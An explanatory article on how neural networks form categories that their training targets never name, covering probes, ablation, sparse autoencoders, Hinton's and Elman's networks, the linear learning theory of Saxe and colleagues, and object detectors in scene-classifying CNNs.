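# Categories that neural networks form although the training signal never names them

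## What it means for a category to be absent from the training signal

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the internal units of a neural network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including ski resorts, hangars and runways. They found a unit that responds strongly to airplanes, although the training labels never marked an airplane as an object. The network formed this category while learning to classify scenes.

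Researchers have also reported such categories in networks that predict text, match pictures with captions, or play board games. These reports come from interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, starts from the point that people design a network's learning procedure but do not specify what the network learns. Nobody has a full list of the categories inside any of the most capable general AI models.

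### Basic terms

A neural network computes an output from an input using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the output is from a target. If a photograph is labeled "runway", a scene classifier has a low loss when it gives "runway" a probability of 0.95 and a high loss when it gives it 0.05. The training signal is whatever the loss compares the output with. This is a label for the scene classifier and usually the next token (a word or a piece of one) for a language model. For other networks, it may be the caption that belongs to a picture or the result of a game. An unnamed category is one that the network tracks although no target in the training signal stands for it.

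The network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output. Each number is the activation of a unit, also called a neuron, on a given input. For example, a unit might have an activation of 30 on a photograph of an airliner and 2 on a photograph of a lawn. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit is one filter that the network applies across the whole picture, so its activations form a map of where the filter matches.

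A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times unit A plus 0.8 times unit B. The sum can track a category even if neither unit does so alone.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside the network, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The second sense is the useful one for unnamed categories, so here a feature is a property of the input that the network represents with a unit or a direction. For example, "contains an airplane" is a feature that unit 150 of the scene classifier represents.

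Researchers have not settled which properties qualify as categories. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider counting any function of the input, but "cat plus car" would then qualify alongside cat and car. They also consider counting only properties that people understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet, and a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on one. They lean towards properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, and concede that this definition is slightly circular. As Barez and colleagues note, most interpretability research looks at concepts that people readily understand, so the known categories that the training signal never names are mostly ones for which people already had a word.

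### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

One might expect a layer with 500 units to hold at most 500 features. Superposition is a way round that limit: the network stores more features than it has units, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If feature *i* has the direction W<sub>i</sub> and is present with strength x<sub>i</sub>, the layer's activations are the sum

h = x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + …

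and a later layer can read feature *i* by measuring how far h points along W<sub>i</sub>. The reading is exact only when the directions stand at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present in most inputs, the networks represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

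If five features have directions of length 1 arranged in a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. A feature of strength 1 therefore also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the −0.81 readings. The 0.31 readings remain as interference unless the network also learns a threshold that cuts them off. When features are rare, they seldom interfere with each other, and representing five with some noise works better than representing two without noise. Large layers can represent far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

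Superposition would explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic units do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units arose even though the network had enough units to give every feature its own.

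If features do overlap in this way, looking at units one by one will miss many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixture. It rewrites the activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖<sub>1</sub>

where D holds the dictionary's directions and z says how strongly each entry is active. The left-hand term punishes a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term punishes activity in z, so that most entries stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. On a sentence about San Francisco, an SAE might rewrite several thousand activations as fifty active entries out of a hundred thousand, one of them active only where the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The entries come without names. People, or other models, supply those afterwards by reading the inputs on which an entry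 is most active, and Barez and colleagues warn that many entries may be illusory or play no part in what the network does.

### Three degrees of "unnamed"

The cases that researchers have studied differ in how thoroughly the training data leaves the category out.

At one extreme, the category appears in neither the targets nor the inputs. For example, a network trained to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves is never given the board position. The moves determine the position, but no symbol in the data records that a black piece is on e4, so the network would have to infer this.

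Airplanes in scene photographs are a milder case. They are visible in the input, but no target represents them. The labels still provide some information about airplanes, because scene classes such as airfield and runway relate to aviation, even if photographs in those classes do not always contain an airplane. An unnamed category can therefore be closely correlated with a named one.

In the mildest cases of absence, the data contains words for the category, but nothing marks which examples belong to it. A model trained to predict the text of product reviews will often have "disappointing" as a target, but no target marks a whole review as negative. Similarly, captions may contain people's names without marking which photographs show them, although a caption that names the person in its photograph is close to a label.

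The degree of absence affects which rival explanations a researcher has to rule out. A supposed sentiment unit might respond to a handful of words such as "great" rather than to the sentiment of the whole review. A supposed airplane unit might respond to tarmac or open sky. The unseen board has no such surface cue, but the researcher's measuring instrument may itself be working out the position from the moves.

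### Three claims and their tests

The statement "the network has a category for airplanes" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and usability* much the same split across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. In these fields, "representation" can mean a state that carries information, one that carries it in a usable form, or one that the system actually uses.

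The weakest claim is that a researcher can read the category out of the network's activations. The test is a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input. To probe for airplanes, a researcher records the activations on photographs with and without airplanes, trains the probe to tell the two apart, and scores it on new photographs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes did well even on networks with random weights, so the score should be compared with the score on a random network. Another check is to shuffle the labels; a probe that still scores well is memorising examples. The probe also has to be simple, because a powerful enough one could find airplanes in the raw pixels, which would not show what the network has learned. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain all the information needed to identify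 an object, but in a form that takes a great deal of further processing to use.

A stronger claim is that one unit or direction carries the category, and researchers test this by measuring selectivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show airplanes, and a unit responds strongly to 50 photographs, 40 of which show airplanes. Its precision is 80% (40 of 50) and its recall is 40% (40 of 100). For images, researchers can also measure how well the unit's active area matches the airplane's location, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the overlap between the two areas divided by their combined area. If the unit is active over 300 pixels and the airplane covers 500, with 200 in common, the IoU is 200/600, or one third. Researchers often call a unit with high scores a detector, but they do not agree on how high the scores must be.

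If a single unit responds selectively to a category, the category can be read from the network's activations, since a cut-off on that unit's activation is already a probe. A successful probe doesn't imply a selective unit, because the probe can combine faint traces from hundreds of units. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, gives the researcher a direction, but perhaps the wrong one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports an objection by Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe may have picked up some other property that happened to accompany the intended one in its training examples. A fair test of the direction needs new inputs that have only one of the two properties, such as airplanes indoors and runways without airplanes.

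The strongest claim is that the network uses the category, and testing it means intervening in the network. Ablation removes a unit or direction, for instance by holding it at zero, and measures what the network then does worse, to test whether the network needs it. Steering sets the unit or direction to a chosen value, to test whether changing it is enough to change the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the board-game case as an example. There, steering means altering the activations that a probe reads as a black piece on e4 and checking whether the predicted moves fit the altered board. Because steering can succeed with values that never occur on ordinary inputs, the two tests together give better evidence than either alone.

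### Why a readable category may go unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from the networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was within two points of this on networks trained on an equal number of pairs in mixed tenses. The filter used to select past-tense pairs matched the probe's labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data, but this hardly explains why the two groups scored so similarly.

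Part of the explanation is that the networks started with pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned earlier from other text. When networks trained on the full set of sentence pairs started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. Much of what the probe found therefore came from the pretrained embeddings. Anyone who calls a category absent from the training signal has to check every signal that shaped the network, including any from earlier training.

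In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about a grammatical property from BERT to test whether the model used it. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's final layer, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words and, as a control, did the same after removing an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

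| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
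| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell quite well whether a word began a phrase, yet BERT performed no worse after that information was removed. Parts of speech were about as easy to read, but removing them did heavy damage, well beyond that of removing random directions. The row for grammatical relations shows why the comparison with random removal matters, because removing almost any 738 of the 768 directions would have ruined the model. Parts of speech also show that a network can use a category that no single direction carries.

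The 94% baseline is high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word masked, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT made at most slight use of phrase starts at that stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

Even when a network uses something close to what a probe reads, the probe can point to the wrong part of it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model and broke its direction down into SAE features. Removing features chosen with their activity taken into account flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's direction. This is one probe in one setting, but it is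 enough to show that a probe's weights do not by themselves identify what the model relies on.

Ablation can also miss information that a network uses. Elazar and colleagues removed only what a linear probe could find, and a network may hold the same information in another form or in a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a drop in performance as evidence that the network uses the information, but do not treat unchanged performance as proof that it does not.

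## Why prediction can create a category: two small networks worked through

If a category helps a network predict its targets, training to reduce the loss will tend to form that category, even when no target names it. Two networks are small enough to show how this happens. Geoffrey Hinton trained the first on family relationships in 1986, and we can read from its weights what each internal unit responds to. The second is a simplified network whose learning follows an exact formula, so we can calculate which categories it forms and in what order.

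### Hinton's family trees

For *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact in the trees has three terms, as in "Colin has aunt Jennifer", and the network had to supply the third term from the first two. With twelve relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, the trees yield 104 such questions. Some questions have two right answers, since Colin, for example, has two aunts, and the network had to give both.

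| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the person, 12 for the relationship |
| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relationship |
| Third | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer |

Each person had one input unit, and only that unit was on when the question concerned that person. In this input, Colin was no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to any of the Italians. Hinton chose it to remove every cue that might have suggested the right features. Neither the input nor the output marked nationality, generation or branch of the family.

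Hinton trained the network from random starting weights on 100 of the 104 questions, going through them 1,500 times. Afterwards it answered all 100 correctly. That is not hard to achieve, and Hinton was more interested in the six hidden units that receive input about the person. Since only one person's input unit is on at a time, the 24 weights into a hidden unit show how it responds to each of the 24 people. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

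Hinton's explanation is that such units allow what he calls micro-inferences. Husbands and wives in these trees belong to the same generation. If one unit is on for old people, a unit in the next layer can detect the combination "old person, has husband" and raise the activation of every old person in the output. That one unit helps with every old wife in both families, whereas storing the facts separately would take a unit for each. Six on-off units have 64 possible settings, enough for an arbitrary code to give all 24 people different patterns, so the narrow layer did not force this solution by itself. But an arbitrary code would have no unit that stands for "old", so the network could not use this shortcut.

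None of the six person units encoded sex, which is surprising because sex matters to almost every relationship in the list. Hinton suggests this is probably because each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman no matter whose aunt she is, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship like "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the person's sex, because the answer would depend on it. He did not run that version, but it would be a good test of the whole idea because it would change the questions while keeping the same people.

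The sentence-pair networks of Ravichander and colleagues, by contrast, encoded a tense distinction that their task did not require, and much of it came from earlier training. Hinton's network started from random weights, so its categories could not have come from earlier training.

Hinton did no ablation to test whether the network used these categories, but his training procedure gives some evidence that it did. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if the updates that reduced the error kept increasing it again. Large weights into the nationality unit therefore suggest that the unit was reducing the error. The network also got all four held-back questions right in one run and three of them right in another run that began from different random weights. These results are encouraging, though the test was very small.

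The held-out questions rule out the explanation that the network relied on direct correlations between input units and output units. In each question, the person had never occurred with the correct answer during training, but had occurred with other answers. A method that relied on such correlations would have learned to avoid the correct answer.

### Word classes from the order of words

Hinton's network had people and relationships represented in separate groups of units. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave a network much less help. A program generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences from a 29-word vocabulary, using templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun". The network received only the resulting stream of 27,534 words, without breaks between sentences, and had to predict each next word. Each word again had its own input unit. The network had 150 hidden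 units and received their previous activations as additional input, which gave it a memory of earlier words.

After the network had trained on six passes through the stream, Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word and grouped words with similar averages. Verbs fell into one large group and nouns into another. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Large animals formed their own class because dragons, unlike cats, can smash things in these sentences. The template program had used these classes, but no input or target represented any of them. The network learned only which words occur together, and Elman adds that it had no way to connect a class such as "breakable" with anything in the world.

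Averages for nouns could resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing, a problem Elman credits Tony Plate with spotting. The hidden activations depend on the preceding words as well as the current one, and nouns tend to follow similar words. Elman therefore clustered all the individual activation patterns without averaging, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This check helps, but it is weaker than comparing the network with an untrained one, as Belinkov recommends for probes, because even random weights could keep the 29 words apart.

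Elman tested how much the context contributes by replacing "man" with an invented word, "zog", and running the new sentences through the trained network without further training. The hidden activations for "zog" had the same position among the other words as those for "man". Training had never adjusted the weights from the input unit for "zog", so its position must have come from the words around it.

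Later work found the same kind of structure with less artificial material. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, Huebner and Willits (2018) trained Elman's type of network and a more elaborate one on five million words of real speech to children under four. They report that both formed grammatical and semantic structure. Networks can also form categories of things other than words. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained Elman's network on strings from a small artificial grammar, and its hidden activations clustered by what the symbols so far implied about the next one.

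### A network whose learning can be solved

Hinton and Elman trained their networks and then looked inside them. Working out in advance which categories will form requires a network simple enough to analyze exactly. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used a linear network with one hidden layer. The network receives an item x, such as a canary, computes hidden activations h = W<sub>1</sub>x, and predicts the item's properties as W<sub>2</sub>h. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the squared error.

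Everything this network learns comes from the correlations between inputs and outputs. If each item has its own input unit and appears equally often, these correlations amount to a table of which item has which property, multiplied by a constant that only changes the time scale. The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks that table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes:

table = s<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + s<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

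In each mode, v gives every item a score and u gives every property a score. Multiplying each item score by each property score gives a table, and the singular value s measures how strongly that pattern contributes. A mode that gives animals positive scores and plants negative ones represents the animal–plant distinction, and its scores in u show which properties go with each group.

If the weights start out very small, the network learns each mode separately from the others. The strength a of a mode grows from a small starting value a<sub>0</sub> to its full value s along an S-shaped curve:

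a(t) = s e<sup>2st/τ</sup> / (e<sup>2st/τ</sup> − 1 + s/a<sub>0</sub>)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The shape is easier to understand from the rate of growth, which is 2a(s − a)/τ. The factor a is there because a signal has to pass through two sets of weights. While the weights on one side of the hidden layer are tiny, adjusting those on the other side barely changes the output, so learning starts slowly and then feeds on itself. The factor (s − a) is what remains to be learned, and it brings growth to a stop at s. A mode that starts at a tiny value ε comes within ε of its full strength after a time of

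t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

so the learning time falls roughly in proportion as s rises.

A network without a hidden layer has no such factor a. Each of its modes grows at the rate (s − b)/τ, where b is the mode's current strength, so at any given time the network has learned the same fraction of every mode. It can end up with the same predictions, but it does not learn strong distinctions first.

### Six items and seven properties

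Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Their example is a little too easy for unnamed categories, because both animals can move and neither plant can, so the target "can move" already singles out the animals. The following table has no such target.

| | Canary | Dog | Salmon | Oak | Pine | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is alive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
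| Is warm-blooded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lays eggs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a trunk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drops its leaves in autumn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is prickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distinction between animals and plants is one of the table's modes, even though no property belongs to all the animals and only to them. To check this, we can score each animal +1 and each plant −1, then score each property by adding up the scores of the items that have it. "Is alive" gets 3 − 3 = 0, each animal property gets 2, and each plant property gets −2. We then rescore each item by adding up the scores of its properties. The dog gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, as does every other animal, and every plant gets −4. These scores are the original ones multiplied by 4, so the pattern is a mode, and its singular value is the square root of 4, which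 is 2.

The same procedure finds the other modes. If all six items start with +1, each comes back with 10, so the pattern common to all of them has the singular value √10, or about 3.16. If the dog starts with +1, the salmon with −1 and everything else with 0, the pattern comes back unchanged, with a singular value of 1. There are two independent patterns of this kind among the animals and two among the plants, so the full list of singular values is √10, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

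If every mode starts at one millionth, the formula for the learning time predicts that the network will learn the common pattern almost perfectly by 4.7τ, the animal–plant distinction by 7.3τ and the differences between single items by 13.8τ. The next table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at three earlier moments, and what it predicts for "is warm-blooded" at each.

| Time | Common pattern | Animal–plant | Single items | Dog | Salmon | Oak |
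|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3τ | 98% | 8% | under 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4.5τ | 100% | 97% | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 9τ | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At 3τ the network predicts "warm-blooded" with nearly the same strength for all six items, about one third, because a third of them are warm-blooded. By 4.5τ it has separated the animals from the plants but barely distinguishes a dog from a salmon. It assigns every animal property to every animal with a strength of about two thirds, and its hidden activations for the three animals are almost identical. At this point the hidden layer represents the category of animals and very little else about them, although no target stood for "animal".

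The network groups the animals together because their properties overlap. Any two animals share one of the three animal properties, while an animal and a plant share only "is alive". Learning the distinction improves the predictions for 30 entries of the table at once and worsens them for only six. Measured by squared error, the common pattern accounts for 10/18 of the table, the animal–plant distinction for 4/18, and each difference between single items for 1/18.

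The salmon's value for "is warm-blooded" climbs to about two thirds before it drops to zero, although the data never linked the two. Saxe and colleagues find the same rise and fall for "can fly" in their salmon, and compare it with children who believe for a time that worms have bones. The value rises at first because getting most animals roughly right lowers the total error fastest, even though it makes a few entries worse for a while. A network without a hidden layer never shows this effect, so its value here would stay at about zero throughout.

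The stages separate less cleanly when the starting weights are larger. If every mode starts at 0.01 instead of one millionth, the network has learned 36% of the single-item differences by the time it has learned 94% of the animal–plant distinction. The order stays the same, but the network never reaches a point where it has learned the category and almost nothing finer.

A small hidden layer can keep a network at the coarse stage permanently. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) points out that a network of this kind with too few hidden units learns only as many modes as it has units, starting with the strongest. With two hidden units, the example network would learn only the common pattern and the animal–plant distinction, and never that the salmon is cold-blooded.

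In the fully trained network, the predictions also depend on the category. Removing the animal–plant direction from the hidden layer would lower the prediction that a dog is warm-blooded from 1 to 2/3 and raise the same prediction for an oak from 0 to 1/3. The "is alive" prediction would not change for any animal or plant.

### When a category is too weak to form

Real data is noisier than a table of ones and zeros, and plenty of well-defined groups are useless for prediction. Saxe and colleagues give the example of things that are red and cannot swim. To find out which groups a network can pick up, they hid a category in random data. The data has N<sub>o</sub> items and N<sub>f</sub> properties. The category consists of K<sub>o</sub> of the items, and K<sub>f</sub> of the properties occur in them with probability p, compared with a background probability q everywhere else. Whether the network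 learns the category depends on a single number, its coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K<sub>o</sub>K<sub>f</sub> / √(N<sub>o</sub>N<sub>f</sub>)

If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. If C is above 1, the network learns the category better as C grows.

Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and each property typical of the category occurs in 40% of its members and 10% of other items. The part in square brackets is then 1. A category of 40 items with 40 typical properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it, even though the average member lacks most of the typical properties. With 30 items and 30 properties, the coherence is 0.71, and the network does not learn the category.

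Prediction turns a group of inputs into a category if enough of the targets vary together across the group. How many is enough depends on the rest of the data, so a group of 40 can fall below the threshold just because the network has to learn about many more unrelated things.

### What the linear account leaves out

The theory of Saxe and colleagues explains why items that share predictions come to be represented similarly. Its most serious limit is that it does not cover the micro-inferences that made generation and family branch useful in Hinton's network, one of the networks it is meant to explain. A linear network uses only the correlations between single inputs and single outputs. Hinton showed that these correlations would have given the wrong answers to his held-out questions, because the right answer depends on the combination of a person and a relationship. No linear network that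 receives the two as separate inputs can represent such combinations.

The inputs are also idealised, because the exact solution assumes that they are nearly uncorrelated, as when every item has its own input unit. But photographs of dogs and canaries have pixel similarities that have little to do with either animal, and a network must identify the item in each photograph before it can relate that item to its properties.

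The theory also gives no reason for a category to occupy a single unit. Rotating the hidden activations, along with the weights that read them, leaves the network's output unchanged. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the same data from different small random weights. The individual units responded to different mixtures of items in each network, but the similarities between items across the whole hidden layer were nearly identical. So the theory predicts a direction for "animal", but which units that direction involves depends on the random starting weights. Each of Hinton's units applies a nonlinear squashing function separately, so the activations can't be rotated in this way, but that alone does not explain why unit 1 came to represent nationality so neatly. The same question arises on a larger scale for the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found.

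A mode need not be a category either. For items arranged in a ring, such as the months of the year, the modes are waves around the ring rather than categories. Even in the six-item example, the four modes of strength 1 are not unique, because any rotation among them fits the data equally well.

The coarse-to-fine order has some support outside linear networks. In a simulation by Rogers and McClelland, a network with nonlinear units first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual species. Saxe and colleagues later derived the order partly to explain this result.

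### Newer theories of when concepts form

Next-word prediction can also be described by a table, with words and contexts instead of animals. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) build one with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. They show that a model with enough freedom arranges its words and contexts along the modes of this table, and they use the solution of Saxe and colleagues to argue that the model learns modes with larger singular values first.

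Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest mode separates animals such as "dog" and "shark" from plants such as "tulip". Another mode separates mammals from other animals, but its scores for the contexts are harder to interpret. Among the animal contexts it contrasts warm blood with living in water, and among the plant contexts it contrasts growing roots with reproducing by pollen. Zhao and Thrampoulidis accept that many modes have no meaning a person would recognise. They recover "mammal" and "feline" from combinations of positive and negative scores on several modes. Anyone trying to predict a large model's concepts from its data would face the same problem, because a single mode often doesn't correspond to a concept.

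Their model also differs from a working language model. It can place each context anywhere, whereas a real model has to compute that position from the words. The result on arrangement assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, which large models do not have. The argument about order relies on squared error, but language models train on a different loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis add a plausible reason for the same coarse-to-fine order to appear when the targets are words.

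Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tries to detect the moment of formation in networks that are not linear. The method fits a set of round clusters to a network's activations while the network trains, without influencing the training. As long as the clusters are broad, the best fit places all of them at the average of the data. Once they are narrow enough, that arrangement becomes unstable and they split apart along the direction in which the activations vary most. If β is the clusters' precision (one divided by their variance), the split becomes possible at

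β<sub>c</sub> = 1/λ<sub>max</sub>

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the variance of the activations along that direction. If that variance is 4, for example, the clusters can split once their own variance falls below 4. The same calculation then applies within each new cluster, which again puts broad divisions before fine ones. Yang takes the crossing of β<sub>c</sub> as the working definition of a concept's emergence.

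The experiments make this definition hard to accept. In one set, a small network learned addition modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing a sum by 97) from 30% of the possible sums. Such networks often show grokking, in which they memorise the training examples early and learn to solve new ones much later. Here the crossing came at about step 37, and success on new sums came at about step 8,900. The crossing came just as early in three runs without weight decay, the continual shrinking of weights that Hinton also used, and none of those runs had learned to solve new sums after 50,000 steps. On a standard set of small photographs, an image network was already past the critical point before training, when its weights were still random. Yang does distinguish the crossing, which makes a split possible, from the later moment when structure becomes visible. But the crossing comes equally early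 in networks that succeed and networks that fail, so it can't be used to determine when a concept forms.

The delay itself is more informative for the account by Saxe and colleagues. With the same data and learning rate, Yang found that reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed success on new sums from step 8,900 to step 38,150, and reducing it to 0.1 delayed success to step 147,167. In the linear theory, learning time depends on the singular value, the starting weights and the learning rate. Weight decay does not appear in that formula, yet it changed the timing here by a factor of more than sixteen. The categories in this experiment were the 97 possible answers, which are named targets, so the result is not direct evidence about unnamed categories. Still, it is a reason to trust the theory more on the order in which a network learns concepts than on when it learns them.

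Yang's other main experiment does involve an unnamed category, the part of speech. Yang trained sparse autoencoders for 20,000 steps on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model that was already fully trained. Yang scored each dictionary entry by taking the 100 tokens that activated it most and measuring the share that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. Before about step 200, an entry's score was almost useless for predicting its final score, but by step 1,000 it was a useful predictor. The tenth of entries that scored highest at step 1,000 averaged 82% at the end, compared with 47% for the lowest tenth and 22% for randomly chosen tokens.

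An entry that scores well early therefore tends to score well later, though not necessarily for the same part of speech. Because Pythia's weights never changed, the experiment can show when dictionary entries become selective but not when Pythia learned to tell nouns from verbs.

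## Object detectors in networks trained to name scenes

Hinton and Elman gave every person or word its own input unit. A network that classifies photographs receives only pixels, so it has to identify what a picture contains before it can use that information. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic study of the categories such a network forms when its labels name only scenes. Quoc Le had earlier reported units that responded to faces and cats in a network trained without labels, but Zhou and colleagues examined whole layers and found many more kinds of object.

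The researchers studied networks trained to name scenes because the categories these networks form should be easier to recognise. A network trained to identify dogs might break a dog into parts that have no names, which a researcher could easily overlook. Most things in a bedroom have names, such as bed, lamp and cabinet.

### One design, two sets of labels

Zhou and colleagues compared two AlexNet convolutional networks, one trained to name scenes and the other to name objects. The object network learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that mostly show a single object each.

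| | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.4 million | 1.3 million |
| Labels | 205 kinds of scene | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Accuracy on its own task | 50.0% | 57.4% |

Both networks started from random weights and used no other data, so no object label shaped the scene network. This avoids the problem that pretrained word embeddings caused in Ravichander and colleagues' study of tense.

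Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph the scene network relies on by simplifying photographs that it classified correctly. They repeatedly removed the region whose removal lowered the score of the correct class least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. For photographs in which people had outlined every object, they removed whole objects. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of the art galleries and bookcases in 96% of the bookstores.

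The network's answer therefore depends heavily on the region that contains the bed. But the network could be using the colours and edges in that region without representing them as one object, so Zhou and colleagues had to look at its units to find out whether it has a category for beds.

### What each unit responds to

The researchers ran 200,000 images through each network and picked out the ones that activated each unit most. To find out which part of each image the unit was responding to, they made about 5,000 copies of the image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch covered by random noise in a different place, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. A large change meant that the covered patch mattered.

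Averaging these maps over a unit's top images gives its receptive field, the area of the image that affects it. The architecture allows a unit in pool5, the scene network's last convolutional stage, to respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured fields averaged 72 pixels. Most of these units therefore responded to something much smaller than the whole scene.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then named the units. For each unit, they saw its 60 top images, with the area that triggered the response marked, and described in their own words what these had in common. They also marked the images that did not fit and placed the concept in one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. As a check, three images that the unit responded to very negatively were mixed in, and workers could submit their answers only if they had marked all three as not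 fitting.

A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fitted the worker's description. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Early layers mostly had units for colours and simple elements, while later layers had more units for objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the object network, which had received object labels for every training image.

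In pool5 of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp, so the network did not represent all lamps with a single unit. The other 115 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that these units may represent textures or parts.

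These precision scores are somewhat inflated, because the worker chose the description after looking at the images and could pick whatever fitted most of them. The scores also don't measure recall. For a lamp unit, the top 60 images don't show how many of the other 199,940 contain a lamp but failed to activate the unit.

### Why buildings and lamps

Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for why the network formed these categories and not others. It might form categories for the objects that appear most often in its training images, or for the objects that help most in telling scenes apart.

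The test used 8,220 photographs from the same 205 kinds of scene, in which people had marked all the objects. The number of pool5 units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the photographs. The correlation was 0.84 with the object's usefulness, measured as the number of kinds of scene for which it was the single most informative object.

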